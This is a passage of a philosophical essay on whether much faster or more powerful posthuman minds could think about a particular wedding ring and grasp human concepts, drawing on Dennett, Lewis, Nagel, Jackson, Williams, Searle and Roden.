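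The fast mind could satisfy any of Evans's conditions. It could watch the ring with a long exposure, recognise it by its scratches, or know that it was the only ring on the table. It could also keep a file on the ring and update it once a subjective day, or about twelve times per ordinary second. It might track the ring better than the owner does, because if a thief took two seconds to swap the ring for a copy in view of the camera, the mind would have about 23 subjective days to observe the swap.

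The danger is that the mind might forget the ring. If its memory were no better than a human's, it might lose its file on the ring during the century that the ring lay still, just as a very old person might no longer remember a ring she saw as a child. The mind would then lose reference to the ring, at least until it consulted its records, but the cause would be poor memory, not slow perception.

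A mind that ran a million times slower would have the opposite problem. The ring's hour on the table would pass in 3.6 thousandths of a subjective second, and the mind would probably never notice the ring there. But it could still study a photograph of the ring and wonder what happened to it. In the same way, a detective can think about a particular bullet that nobody saw in flight, because she has the hole in the wall and the bullet itself.

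All this assumes that the mind treats the ring as an object. Even if it does, the fast mind may not find the ring worth watching for 114 years. On Jeshion's view, it might then never open a mental file on the ring. But if the ring began to matter to it, it could examine the ring for a subjective day before the owner finished blinking.

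## Whether a far more powerful mind would recognise ordinary objects

A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one can still see a ring on the table. A mind that could follow every atom in the kitchen might have no reason to. It could work out where all the gold will be at noon without ever treating the gold as a single thing. People talk about rings partly because they can't keep track of atoms, so perhaps *ring* is a crutch that a stronger mind would throw away, along with *table* and *person*. The argument goes like this:

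1. A mind that can follow the world in fine enough detail doesn't need the category *ring* to predict anything.
2. A mind that doesn't need a category won't have it.
3. A mind without the category *ring* can't think about any particular ring.
4. So a mind that can follow the world in fine enough detail can't think about the ring on the table.

People have many categories they don't need for prediction, such as *unicorn*, so a powerful mind may have the category *ring* even if it doesn't need it. The case of the visitor from a society without marriage or jewellery suggests that a mind can also think about a ring without having that category. But the visitor at least thought of the ring as a thing. The argument is more worrying if the powerful mind has no category for anything larger than an atom, because it is then hard to say what would make its thoughts be about the ring rather than about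 half of the gold, or about the gold together with the air in the middle.

### The Martians on Wall Street

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett replies to a version of this worry that concerns people. He thinks that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We could instead take the physical stance and predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Or we could take the design stance and assume that it will do what it is designed to do, as you do when you expect an alarm clock to go off at seven without knowing what is inside it.

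The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a clever enough observer wouldn't need the intentional stance. Suppose Martians understood us as well as engineers understand a thermostat. They would be "Laplacean" predictors, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that complete knowledge of the physical facts and laws would reveal the entire future. On Wall Street they would see clouds of particles instead of brokers and buildings, yet they could predict days ahead which ink marks would appear on the paper tape recording the closing Dow Jones average. If people aren't believers from the Martians' point of view, then whether anyone has beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is.

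Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have dialled with his thumb, had a cold, or left the call to a colleague, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Dennett says that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern in the world. He compares them to someone who knows all about one spark plug but doesn't realise that a different device would work in the same socket.

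He then imagines a contest. A Martian and an Earthling are watching when the telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. She says hello to somebody she calls "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after an immense calculation, which has to show, for example, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look like magic, because it would not understand how he could know that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

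Dennett admits that the story has a serious flaw. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so it already treats him as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. If it can see the pattern in him, it should be able to see it in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggests patching the story by having the Earthling learn the Martians' language and disguise himself as one of them.

A member of an Oxford audience raised the further objection that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations and so foresee his prediction. Dennett answers that the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information produced a true sentence. This is only partly convincing. The Martian could trace every step from the sound of Mrs Gardner's voice to the Earthling's prediction, and every step from her husband's telephone to the drive. It would lack a general explanation of why such predictions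 usually come true, but it might not want one.

Dennett also claims that the Martians can't lack the concepts of belief and desire, even if they never apply them to us. He thinks that beings that observe, theorise, predict and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs and desires. He considers invulnerable beings that do none of these things, but says he can't see why we would call them intelligent. This seems too quick as a reply about posthumans, because a hyperplastic agent could predict a great deal and yet might have no use for describing itself in terms of beliefs and desires.

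Even if Dennett is right, a Martian with the concept of belief needn't have the concept of a ring. But it would have a good reason to acquire that concept as soon as it took the intentional stance towards someone looking for her ring. Suppose she opens a drawer, shuts it, looks under the soap dish and swears. To predict what she will do next from her beliefs, the Martian has to work out what she believes, and the obvious answer is that her ring is somewhere in the kitchen.

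People who know the physics of a thing sometimes still take the intentional stance and describe it as if it had a mind. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) gives the example of tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres link up into snakes, which swim about, catch loose spheres and speed up as they grow. Physicists can explain all this with Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations and the equations of fluid flow, but one of the discoverers joked that the creature had a very bad temper. Beim Graben points out that this physics itself leaves out a lot of detail, since the equations of fluid flow don't track individual molecules. So these physicists are not Laplacean Martians, who would track every particle, and their example shows only that knowing more physics needn't stop someone from describing a thing in other ways.

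### Counting bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if some observers can do without the pattern. For example, you can always send someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety, by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a few exceptions, you can send the rule and the exceptions instead, which takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

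*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest* (Gładziejewski, 2025) uses a smaller example, the sixteen digits 0110111001101110. To keep the sums easy, we count only the digits in the repeated part of a rule and add one bit for each digit the rule gets wrong.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out all sixteen digits | 16 | 0 | 16 |
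| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Repeat 10 eight times | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Gładziejewski discusses the rules in the top two rows, along with one that takes 12 bits. The rules in the bottom two rows tie with each other and do better than all of these. The longer one makes no mistakes, while the other is very short and often wrong. A mind that hated mistakes might choose a different rule from a mind that was short of memory, but both would be following a real pattern.

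The ring passes this kind of test easily. Five grams of pure gold contain about 15,000 billion billion atoms. If you know the ring's shape and that it is sliding across the table at ten centimetres a second, you know roughly where all of them will be a second from now. A list of every atom's position would be far longer and slightly more accurate, since each atom jiggles a little, but people looking for a ring don't need the extra accuracy.

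On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists whether or not anybody can find the shorter description, so it also exists whether or not anybody would benefit from it. The ring is therefore no less real if a mind with unlimited memory and speed gains nothing from a shorter description. Such a mind might never look for the ring, however. Dennett agrees that physical predictions are more accurate than the others but usually take an unbearable amount of computing, and the Martians don't have that limit.

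Even if its predictions were perfect, such a mind could miss what some of them have in common. Suppose a ring's owner asks whether she would have noticed if a jeweller had replaced one of its gold atoms with another. The mind works out what would have happened and answers no. It can repeat this for every other atom and get the same answer. To say what all these cases have in common, it would need to think of something that stays the same when the atoms change. Nothing prevents it from doing this, which is very close to thinking of the ring.

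Actual posthumans would also have limits, because they would be part of the world they were predicting. Even if a posthuman could store everything about one atom in a single atom of its memory, recording a whole kitchen would take as many atoms of memory as there are in the kitchen. Recording the street outside would take as many more as there are in the street. Long before it had recorded the whole town, the posthuman would have a reason to use shorter descriptions.

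A posthuman might not describe the world as we do. Dennett points out that creatures with other senses or interests could easily see patterns that we miss, and he borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, but an anteater works through an area full of ants. For the anteater, "ant" would be a mass noun like "rice". A posthuman might treat jewellery the same way, registering a good deal of ring in the bedroom and a little in the kitchen. That would make it less likely to think about one particular ring. But people who normally think of rice by the bowlful can still think about a single grain stuck to their sleeve.

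### Kitchen-rings

The philosopher Eli Hirsch invented a stranger way of dividing things up. Daniel Korman, in *Objects*, describes Hirsch's "incars" as objects that look just like cars in garages but cease to exist if their matter leaves the garage. As you back your car out, the incar gets shorter until it ceases to exist when the front bumper passes the door. Korman also discusses "trogs", each made up of a dog and a tree trunk.

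Suppose a posthuman thinks about kitchen-rings, which are like rings but exist only in kitchens. When a woman carries her ring from the kitchen up to bed, we say that the ring went upstairs. The posthuman thinks that a kitchen-ring shrank to nothing in the doorway while a hall-ring grew in the same place. It never loses track of the gold, and its predictions are as good as ours, but is it thinking about her ring?

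The answer depends on which objects exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* contrasts the ordinary view with permissive views, which recognise more visible objects than we normally do, and eliminative views, which recognise fewer. On a permissive view, the kitchen may contain both a ring and a kitchen-ring made of the same gold, and the posthuman is thinking about the kitchen-ring, which we ignore. On the ordinary view, there are no kitchen-rings, so the posthuman is either thinking about nothing or, more plausibly, thinking about the ring but getting a lot wrong about it, like someone who believes that his neighbour dies every night and is replaced by a double.

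Even on the permissive view, the posthuman could think about the ring by thinking of the series made up of the kitchen-ring, the hall-ring that grew as the kitchen-ring shrank, the stair-ring and the bedroom-ring. This would save it some effort, because it would only need to record that the ring moved, rather than a destruction and a creation at every doorway. That is a reason to expect even quite alien minds to have something like our category of a lasting body, though it doesn't prove that they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* lists Hirsch himself among the defenders of the ordinary view.

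Some philosophers argue that we have no right to prefer rings to kitchen-rings. Our own categories include some odd objects too. A fist ceases to exist when somebody opens her hand, and nobody finds that mysterious. Another argument tries to debunk our beliefs about objects by looking at their origin. Evolution and culture led people to treat some bundles of matter as single things and ignore others because this was useful, and would have done so whether or not those bundles really made up objects. The argument concludes that we shouldn't trust our belief that there are rings, or our belief that there are no trogs. A posthuman that had evolved or been trained differently might hold a different set of beliefs just as firmly and with no better justification.

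One reply to the debunker is that rings cause our beliefs about rings. The owner believes there is a ring on the table because the ring reflects light into her eyes. A debunker will answer that the atoms would reflect the same light even if they didn't make up a ring. Korman, who returns to the subject in *Conservatism, Counterexamples and Debunking*, relies instead on what he calls apprehension. He thinks that people can grasp which bits of matter make something up, so these facts help to explain their beliefs. This would block the debunker's argument, but it is hard to check that anyone has such an ability without relying on the beliefs in question. If humans have it, a posthuman might have lost it or have a better version.

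A debunking argument is about whether we are justified in believing that there are rings. It doesn't show that we can't think about them. If the argument works, the owner should be less sure that there is a ring on her table, but she must be able to think about rings to be less sure of that.

### Lewis's magnets

Interpretationism about words is the view that they have the meanings that the best interpretation of their users would give them. But far too many interpretations fit. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses arguments that, on this view, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. The philosopher David Lewis used reference magnetism, the idea that some things are easier to refer to than others, to answer this problem.

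Suppose we pair the ring with the teapot, and everything else with itself. We then interpret "the ring" as referring to the teapot, and "is gold" as applying to anything whose partner is gold. On this interpretation, "The ring is gold" is true if the teapot's partner is gold. The teapot's partner is the ring, so the sentence is true in exactly the same cases as on the ordinary interpretation. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, this holds for every sentence, so we could never detect the change from which sentences are true.

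Lewis answers that the best interpretation must fit what people say and should also give their words natural meanings as far as possible. The perfectly natural properties are the basic ones that physicists look for, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them from these. Being gold is more natural than being the partner of something gold, so the word "gold" refers to gold things rather than to their partners.

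A posthuman might struggle to think about rings if its thoughts are drawn to "reference magnets", properties that are simple to define in physical terms. Gold can be defined by its atomic number, but a definition of *ring* in terms of particles would be enormous. A definition of *wedding ring* would be even longer because it would have to cover marriage. When the posthuman tried to think about rings, its thoughts might therefore be about gold instead.

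Naturalness would settle what a posthuman's term means only where its use of the term left the matter open. An interpretation has to be judged on both how natural the meaning is and how well it fits that use. Suppose the posthuman applies a term to gold rings and silicone rings but never to gold coins. *Gold* is the more natural meaning, but it would make the posthuman wrong again and again, whereas *ring* fits well. Naturalness favours some meanings of human terms too, and humans still manage to talk about rings.

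The pull towards simpler meanings could matter to a posthuman that had seen only gold wedding rings and knew little about the people who wore them. Its term might then mean something like *small gold band*, which doesn't involve marriage, but the term would still apply to the ring on the table. The same pull favours *ring* over *kitchen-ring*, because defining *kitchen-ring* requires defining both *ring* and *kitchen*.

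It is also doubtful that distance from physics is the right measure of naturalness. Williams argues that in some possible worlds this measure would favour interpreting everyone's words as being about numbers, because everyday things would have such long definitions that the arithmetical interpretation would be simpler. Someone who likes Dennett's account of patterns could instead measure naturalness by how much a category shortens our descriptions of the world, and rings would do much better by that measure.

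### Denying that there are rings

A powerful mind might conclude that there are no rings at all, as some humans already have. Peter van Inwagen holds that the only material things are living organisms and "simples" (things without parts). On his view, the ring's owner exists but her ring does not. *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness* reports one defence of this view, which is that when people seem sure that things like rings exist, they are really sure only that there are simples arranged in certain ways.

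A philosopher who denies that simples (objects without parts) ever make up a ring can still find what the rest of us call his wedding ring. He thinks that some simples on the bedside table are arranged in the shape of a ring. To deny that they make up a ring, he has to know what a ring would be, just as someone who denies that there are witches has to know roughly what a witch would be. A posthuman that rejected rings on these grounds would be disagreeing with most of us about rings, so it would have to be able to think about them.

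A mind that couldn't think of the gold in a ring as arranged in any way would be much worse off. Suppose it has only a list of the ring's atoms and their positions. It can think about all the atoms on the list, but this isn't the same as thinking about the ring. If the owner polishes the ring and rubs off a millionth of a gram, about three million billion of the listed atoms end up on the cloth, while the rest stay in the ring. To follow the ring, the mind would have to drop the atoms on the cloth from its list, and it would need a reason to drop those ones.

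The reason is that those atoms are no longer near the others. A mind that can predict where atoms go must be able to work out the distances between them, and being arranged in a ring is largely a matter of distances, so it already has most of what it needs to find the ring. It would fail only if it couldn't group the things it keeps track of, and that would be a weakness, however good it was at physics. Similarly, a weather model that calculates the wind and pressure at millions of points can simulate a hurricane without having any category for hurricanes, and forecasters use a separate program to find the hurricane in the output.

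## Grasping a human concept and describing it from outside

A posthuman that can find a wedding ring on a kitchen table may still lack the concept *wedding ring*. Similarly, in *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) imagines a Martian scientist with no understanding of what it is to see. The Martian could study rainbows, lightning and clouds, but would never understand their place in human experience.

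Lightning exists independently of how humans perceive it, so people can give up the human way of looking at it and, in Nagel's words, "still be thinking about the same things". When physicists worked out that sound is a wave in the air, they left out what it is like to hear, but they were still studying sound. Pain is different, because it is hard to say what remains of a burn's pain if you leave out how it feels to the person who has it. Nagel thinks that the Martian, by recording every nerve signal from the burnt hand, would be getting further away from the pain.

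Nagel says the concept *rainbow* is connected with a human point of view, but he doesn't say exactly what someone must do, feel or know to have that concept. Whether a posthuman could have human concepts depends a great deal on what having them requires.

### What having a concept might require

One answer is that grasping a concept requires making certain inferences. PhilPapers' *Inferential Theories of Concepts* gives the example of *water*, whose links with concepts such as *liquid* and *drinkable* make it the concept it is on such theories. In some versions only a few links count, so a posthuman could have the concept *wedding ring* if it inferred from a ring that somebody had got married, which it could quickly learn to do. In holistic versions many or all of the links count, so nearly every posthuman would lack the concept, because it would draw different conclusions from ours about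 gold, people and time. But a jeweller and a bride also draw different conclusions about wedding rings, so holism risks implying that one of them lacks the concept too.

McGinn explains in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that Jerry Fodor held a less demanding view, on which having a concept is being able to think about what it refers to, whatever inferences you make. McGinn doubts that this is enough. Nagel's Martian seems to support him, because it can think about rainbows without having the human concept of them. Fodor could answer that the Martian doesn't think of them as rainbows, but then we need to know what thinking of them as rainbows requires.

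Having a concept might also require being able to recognise instances, having had a certain experience, or caring about certain things. Suppose a posthuman has superb instruments and has read everything, but has never seen a colour, felt pain or cared about anyone's marriage. Which concepts it has depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | *Red* | *Pain* | *Wedding ring* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few central inferences | Has it | Has it | Has it |
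| Recognising instances | Has it, if it knows how human eyes work | Probably has it | Has it in most cases |
| Having had the experience | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it, unless being married has a feel of its own |
| Sharing or imagining a concern | Has it | May lack it | May lack it |

Recognising colours takes more than measuring wavelengths. A phone screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light, without any light of the wavelength we call yellow. To sort colours as people do, the posthuman would have to work out how the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the human eye respond. It might also fail to recognise a wedding ring if the couple had used a curtain ring.

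Grasping the concept of pain may require caring about pain as well as having felt it. A mind that thought of pain only as a signal of damage might wonder why people want an anaesthetic when the surgeon will cut them anyway.

### Concepts that depend on experience

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* retells a 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about a scientist called Mary. Mary lives in a black-and-white room and learns all the physical facts about colour vision from lectures on a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time, she seems to learn something new, which is what it is like to see them. Because she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, but he became a physicalist in the late 1990s.

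An argument about posthumans doesn't need Jackson's original conclusion. It needs only the claim that Mary lacked something in the room, and many physicalists accept that. Some say she learns an old fact through a new "phenomenal" concept, which people get by having the experience. Others say she gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but anyone who thinks concepts are abilities may count that as a new concept too. The argument for loss would then be:

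1. Nobody can have the phenomenal concept of red without having had the right kind of experience.
2. Some posthumans have never had an experience of that kind.
3. So those posthumans lack the phenomenal concept of red.

This is fairly convincing, but it rules out little. Mary can already think in her room that ripe tomatoes are red and that red light has a longer wavelength than blue light. A posthuman like her would lack one way of thinking about what it is like to see red.

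Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, notes that people often compare Jackson's argument with Nagel's, although Jackson carefully distinguished them. Jackson was interested in facts that Mary doesn't know. BonJour reads Nagel as suggesting that humans may be unable to acquire the right concepts for a bat's experiences. Posthumans may be closer to Nagel's case, because Mary can get what she lacks by leaving her room, while a mind with nothing like a human visual system can't.

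According to PhilPapers' *Phenomenal Intentionality*, supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory hold that all original intentionality comes from consciousness. Original intentionality isn't borrowed, unlike that of a word on a shopping list, which is about milk only because somebody meant milk by it. If every possible mind works this way, a posthuman without consciousness would have no thoughts of its own about the ring, under any concept.

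But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* points out, the theory can be limited to the intentional states that actually exist, allowing that other possible states might have nothing to do with consciousness. Applying it to posthumans therefore requires a further argument. Woodward offers the beginnings of one by arguing that causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything. If that is right, following the ring with a camera all day isn't enough for thought about it. Supporters of causal theories and teleosemantics would disagree, and can point out that a machine that searches three drawers and stops when it finds the ring behaves very much as if it had been thinking about it.

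On phenomenal intentionality theory, a conscious posthuman would have a better chance of grasping human concepts than an unconscious one, even if its experiences were unlike ours. Somebody blind from birth knows rings mainly by touch, and this doesn't seem to prevent her from having the concept *ring*. Mendelovici defends a strong form of the theory, on which all intentionality comes from conscious experience. Since she thinks that even two people's contents are at best similar, the question would be how similar the posthuman's contents were to ours. *Wedding ring* is a harder case because no particular sensation goes with it. A supporter of the theory might say that thinking has a feel of its own, apart from sights and sounds, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a posthuman's thinking felt similar to ours.

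### Concepts that depend on what people care about

Even a posthuman with human senses might not care about what people care about, and Bernard Williams gives a reason in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) to think it could then lack some of our concepts. He describes an "absolute conception" of the world, which investigators could reach even if they were very different from us. In his example, we know that grass is green, but the concept *green* certainly isn't available to every competent observer, and *grass* probably isn't either. By this standard, a posthuman could share our concept of an element with 79 protons but have no concept like *wedding ring*.

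Richard Rorty thought the idea of a world that is there anyway was empty. If we describe that world using all our beliefs, it contains grass and tables, and if we use none of them, we can't say anything about it. Williams replied that we can use only the beliefs that depend least on our own perspective. Hilary Putnam and John McDowell objected that science depends on a perspective too. If they are right, posthumans might not share our physics, and the concept *gold* would be only somewhat more likely than *wedding ring* to be one they share with us.

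Williams used the term "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. Calling somebody a coward can be factually wrong, but it also criticises him and suggests a reason not to act as he did. *Wedding ring* is mostly descriptive, but somebody with no grasp of *vow*, *faithful* or *betrayal* would hardly know what a wedding ring is for.

In 1981 McDowell argued that outsiders can't follow concepts like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument, which goes like this for *faithful*:

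1. If *faithful* were a neutral description plus approval, someone could learn what it applies to from the description, without understanding the approval.
2. Nobody can learn what it applies to without understanding what people value about it.
3. So *faithful* isn't a neutral description plus approval.

McDowell was arguing against philosophers who divide such concepts into two parts, but some of them accept a version of his claim about outsiders in step 2, which is the claim that bears on posthumans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka split *just* into description and evaluation, yet agree that an outsider couldn't tell which things are just, because she would have to judge which features make a distribution good.

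Suppose a man takes off his wedding ring before a hospital scan. Another time, he takes it off before walking into a bar alone. His friend never takes his ring off, but writes to an old girlfriend every evening and deletes the messages. People who understand marriage will be suspicious of the last two cases but not the first. An outsider who looked only at whether the ring came off would group the first two together.

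R. M. Hare replied that an outsider could notice how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's supporters say the resemblances that matter are evaluative, so no neutral description captures what all the things people call unfaithful have in common. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* offers a more modest explanation of part of the difficulty, arguing that descriptions would not settle what thick terms apply to, whether or not evaluation was part of their meaning. For example, how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may depend on the occasion, and an outsider could learn about occasions.

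A sufficiently powerful posthuman might be able to model people's brains and predict what each of them would call unfaithful, without needing to find any pattern in the cases. It could even predict their corrections. If a husband accused his wife of an affair and then learned she had been at evening classes, the posthuman would have foreseen both the accusation and the apology. So McDowell's claim about outsiders may be false of this posthuman. But it could make these predictions without seeing any reason not to betray someone.

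Williams describes an insightful anthropologist who can follow a community's use of a thick concept, and even join in their discussions, without sharing their values. The anthropologist has to grasp in imagination why the concept matters to them, but Williams says it still "may not really be his". He compares this with school slang that only pupils may use, such as "Weeds" for a certain building. An outsider can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that Smith said so and was right. The outsider has another name for the building, whereas the anthropologist may have nothing better than "what they call *F*". Williams thinks that if the anthropologist can use this phrase intelligently, that shows he understands the concept.

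A posthuman could be like the anthropologist. It might understand *faithful* well enough to advise couples, though it would never think of itself as faithful or unfaithful to anybody.

A posthuman mind might also start with a thick concept and lose it by reflecting on it. Williams imagines a traditional society that never questions its own ways. He thinks a member who begins to ask whether they are good ways to live may stop using the old concepts and lose the knowledge they gave her. Something similar might happen to the ring's owner if she reflected on marriage for three centuries. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving up an outlook may not mean losing its concepts, because a person can set a concept aside or use it to criticise what she used to praise. Atheists, for example, rarely call anything blasphemous in earnest, but many of them could identify what a believer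 would find blasphemous.

### Borrowing, remembering and imagining

A posthuman that doesn't meet the requirements for a concept might borrow it. If Burge's patient can have the concept of arthritis by deferring to his doctor, perhaps a posthuman that can't see can have the concept *red* by deferring to people who can. In 2009 Derek Ball argued that Mary could have the relevant concepts before she left her room. According to Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, he thought she could have them even without a linguistic community.

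People can defer to others about thick concepts too. Williams thought that a good adviser can tell you something you didn't know by pointing out that an action would be cowardly. Similarly, a posthuman about to melt down a dead man's ring for its gold could ask a human and learn that this would be callous. But it would know this only as a tourist knows from a guidebook that a gesture is rude, so it could use the word correctly without sharing the concern behind it.

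A posthuman that used to be human can also rely on memory. Nagel says that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in him now would let him imagine what his later experiences would be like. The ring's owner has an easier task after her enhancements, because she is looking back at experiences she has already had. But she needs more than a good record of them. Some people who go blind as adults find that their visual images fade, though they remember plenty of facts about what they saw. Similarly, she might store every detail of a burn from her human days but no longer be able to recall how the pain felt.

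Memories of caring about something may be more useful. Most adults remember how much it once mattered to be left out of a party, and they can understand a child crying about it even if they no longer mind missing parties. If the owner remembers how upset she was when she thought she had lost her ring, she can probably understand why someone else is on her hands and knees looking for one under the sink. A mind built from scratch has no such memories unless its makers copy them from somebody.

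A mind that has never had a human experience might still be able to imagine it. Nagel admits that taking up another point of view is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he suggests that a person who knew what that was like could roughly imagine a bat's sonar. In what he calls sympathetic imagination, you put yourself into a state that resembles the one you are imagining. People can only use states that a human mind can get into, but a hyperplastic agent could give itself new ones. It could put itself into something like the state of a person with toothache, and then undo the change. If this worked, the agent would meet the requirement that a mind must have had the experience.

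The same agent might give itself new concerns. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* (2003) reports Williams's view that no argument can make someone care about other people's welfare. On this view, something has to expand the person's emotions, most probably a suitable upbringing. An agent that can edit its emotions might not need the upbringing. But some human concerns may be hard to combine with so much control. People take wedding vows seriously partly because they can't switch off the wish to keep them. An agent that could delete that wish at any moment might have to give up the power to rewrite itself, at least for a while, to find out what a vow is like for a human.

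### A human mind inside a larger one

Instead of changing itself, the posthuman could run a model of a human mind. Suppose it models the ring's owner in enough detail that the model has the concept *wedding ring*. Does the posthuman have the concept too?

John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, raises a similar question. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

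According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some of Searle's critics say there would then be two minds in one head, and that the one that understands Chinese isn't the man's.

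The posthuman is like the man who has memorised the rulebook. If those critics are right, the model of the owner may understand what a wedding ring is while the posthuman running it does not. The systems reply doesn't help the posthuman, because having a part that understands is not enough. On that reply, the understanding belongs to the system that produces the answers, and most of the posthuman has nothing to do with producing the model's answers.

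How the model is connected to the rest of the posthuman's mind matters. If the posthuman can only send it questions and read the replies, it is deferring to the model, as it might defer to a human neighbor. If it can inspect every state of the model, it will know that the model is sad about the ring, but a doctor with a perfect brain scanner could know that about a patient without sharing the sadness. If the model's sadness makes the posthuman itself want to find the ring, changes its other plans, and returns when it sees someone else's bare finger, then the concern seems to be the posthuman's own.

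Having a small human part wouldn't necessarily make a posthuman human again. A huge mind could presumably keep that part and still do everything else it does, just as people can learn Finnish without forgetting English. This would be difficult only if the human part interfered with the rest, as the wish to keep a vow might interfere with an agent's ability to rewrite its own wishes.

All this assumes that the model understands something. Searle would deny that it does if it is only a running program. Most supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory would presumably want to know whether the model is conscious. If it is conscious, using it to learn about pain also raises a moral problem, because the posthuman could do so only by hurting it.

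### Why thinking about a concept is easier

Thinking about a concept requires much less than thinking with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke distinguishes concepts by their possession conditions, which a thinker must satisfy to have the concept. A posthuman could know the possession conditions for *red* and know that it doesn't satisfy them, just as someone who isn't allowed to give blood can know the rules for donors. To think about the concept, it only has to single it out, for example as the one that English speakers expressed with the word "red".

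A posthuman could also learn a great deal about the concept *red*. Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that even beings incapable of having them could understand. He didn't expect much from comparisons such as likening red to the sound of a trumpet, and thought the structure of experience would be easier to convey. For example, a posthuman could learn that people find red more like orange than like green. Nagel expected such descriptions to always leave something out, but a history of the concept *red* can omit that and still be about the concept.

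Thinking about human concepts requires the idea that people represent things in one way rather than another. A posthuman that had no use for the concept of *belief* might have no use for this idea either. It might predict to the second when someone would say "wedding ring", yet treat the words only as a noise people make near small pieces of metal.

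## Minds that do not think in beliefs and desires

Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. The argument starts from a theory about human minds, Donald Davidson's anomalous monism. According to this theory, every event is physical (hence "monism"), but no strict laws connect physical descriptions of events with mental ones (hence "anomalous").

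Davidson wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: mental and physical events cause each other, a strict law covers events whenever one causes another, and no strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events. Roden gives the example of Helen, who sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that somebody has murdered Justin. On Davidson's view, the strict law that covers what happened describes Helen's brain and surroundings in the language of physics, without mentioning blood, murder or belief.

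Davidson argues that even a better science couldn't find strict laws that mention beliefs, because we work out what people believe by making sense of everything they say and do together. If Helen picks up a box of plasters and goes to look for Justin, she may have thought only that he had cut himself. Evidence like this can always make us revise what we said she believed, without changing the physical description of her brain.

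Roden's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Every mental state is also a physical state, but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.
2. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of its physical states, and for any belief or desire it has, some alteration would remove it.
3. Without strict laws, the agent can't deduce from a planned alteration what it will believe or want afterwards.
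4. Its past experience can't tell it either, because an alteration may change whatever made that experience a good guide.
5. So the agent can't use beliefs and desires to predict what it, or any other hyperplastic agent, will do.
6. So hyperplastic agents have no use for describing themselves or one another in terms of beliefs and desires.
7. Humans interpret others by assuming that they have mostly sensible beliefs and desires, so humans couldn't interpret these agents.

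Roden calls the outcome in step 6 instrumental elimination. The agents would have stopped talking about beliefs because it no longer helped them, not because they had discovered that there are no beliefs.

Roden introduces these agents with the example of one that dislikes some unpleasant memories it associates with the taste of milk. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent finds the circuits that carry the memories and stops them from activating when it remembers milk.

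This example is awkward for the argument. The agent wants to be rid of certain memories, knows which circuits carry them, and expects its alteration to work. If steps 3 and 4 are right, it has no good reason to expect that. Roden could answer that he is describing the agent in human terms for our benefit, and that it really aims at something purely physical, such as less activity in one circuit when another is active. But then it is hard to see why the agent would have that aim.

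### Rough rules, fixed parts and copies

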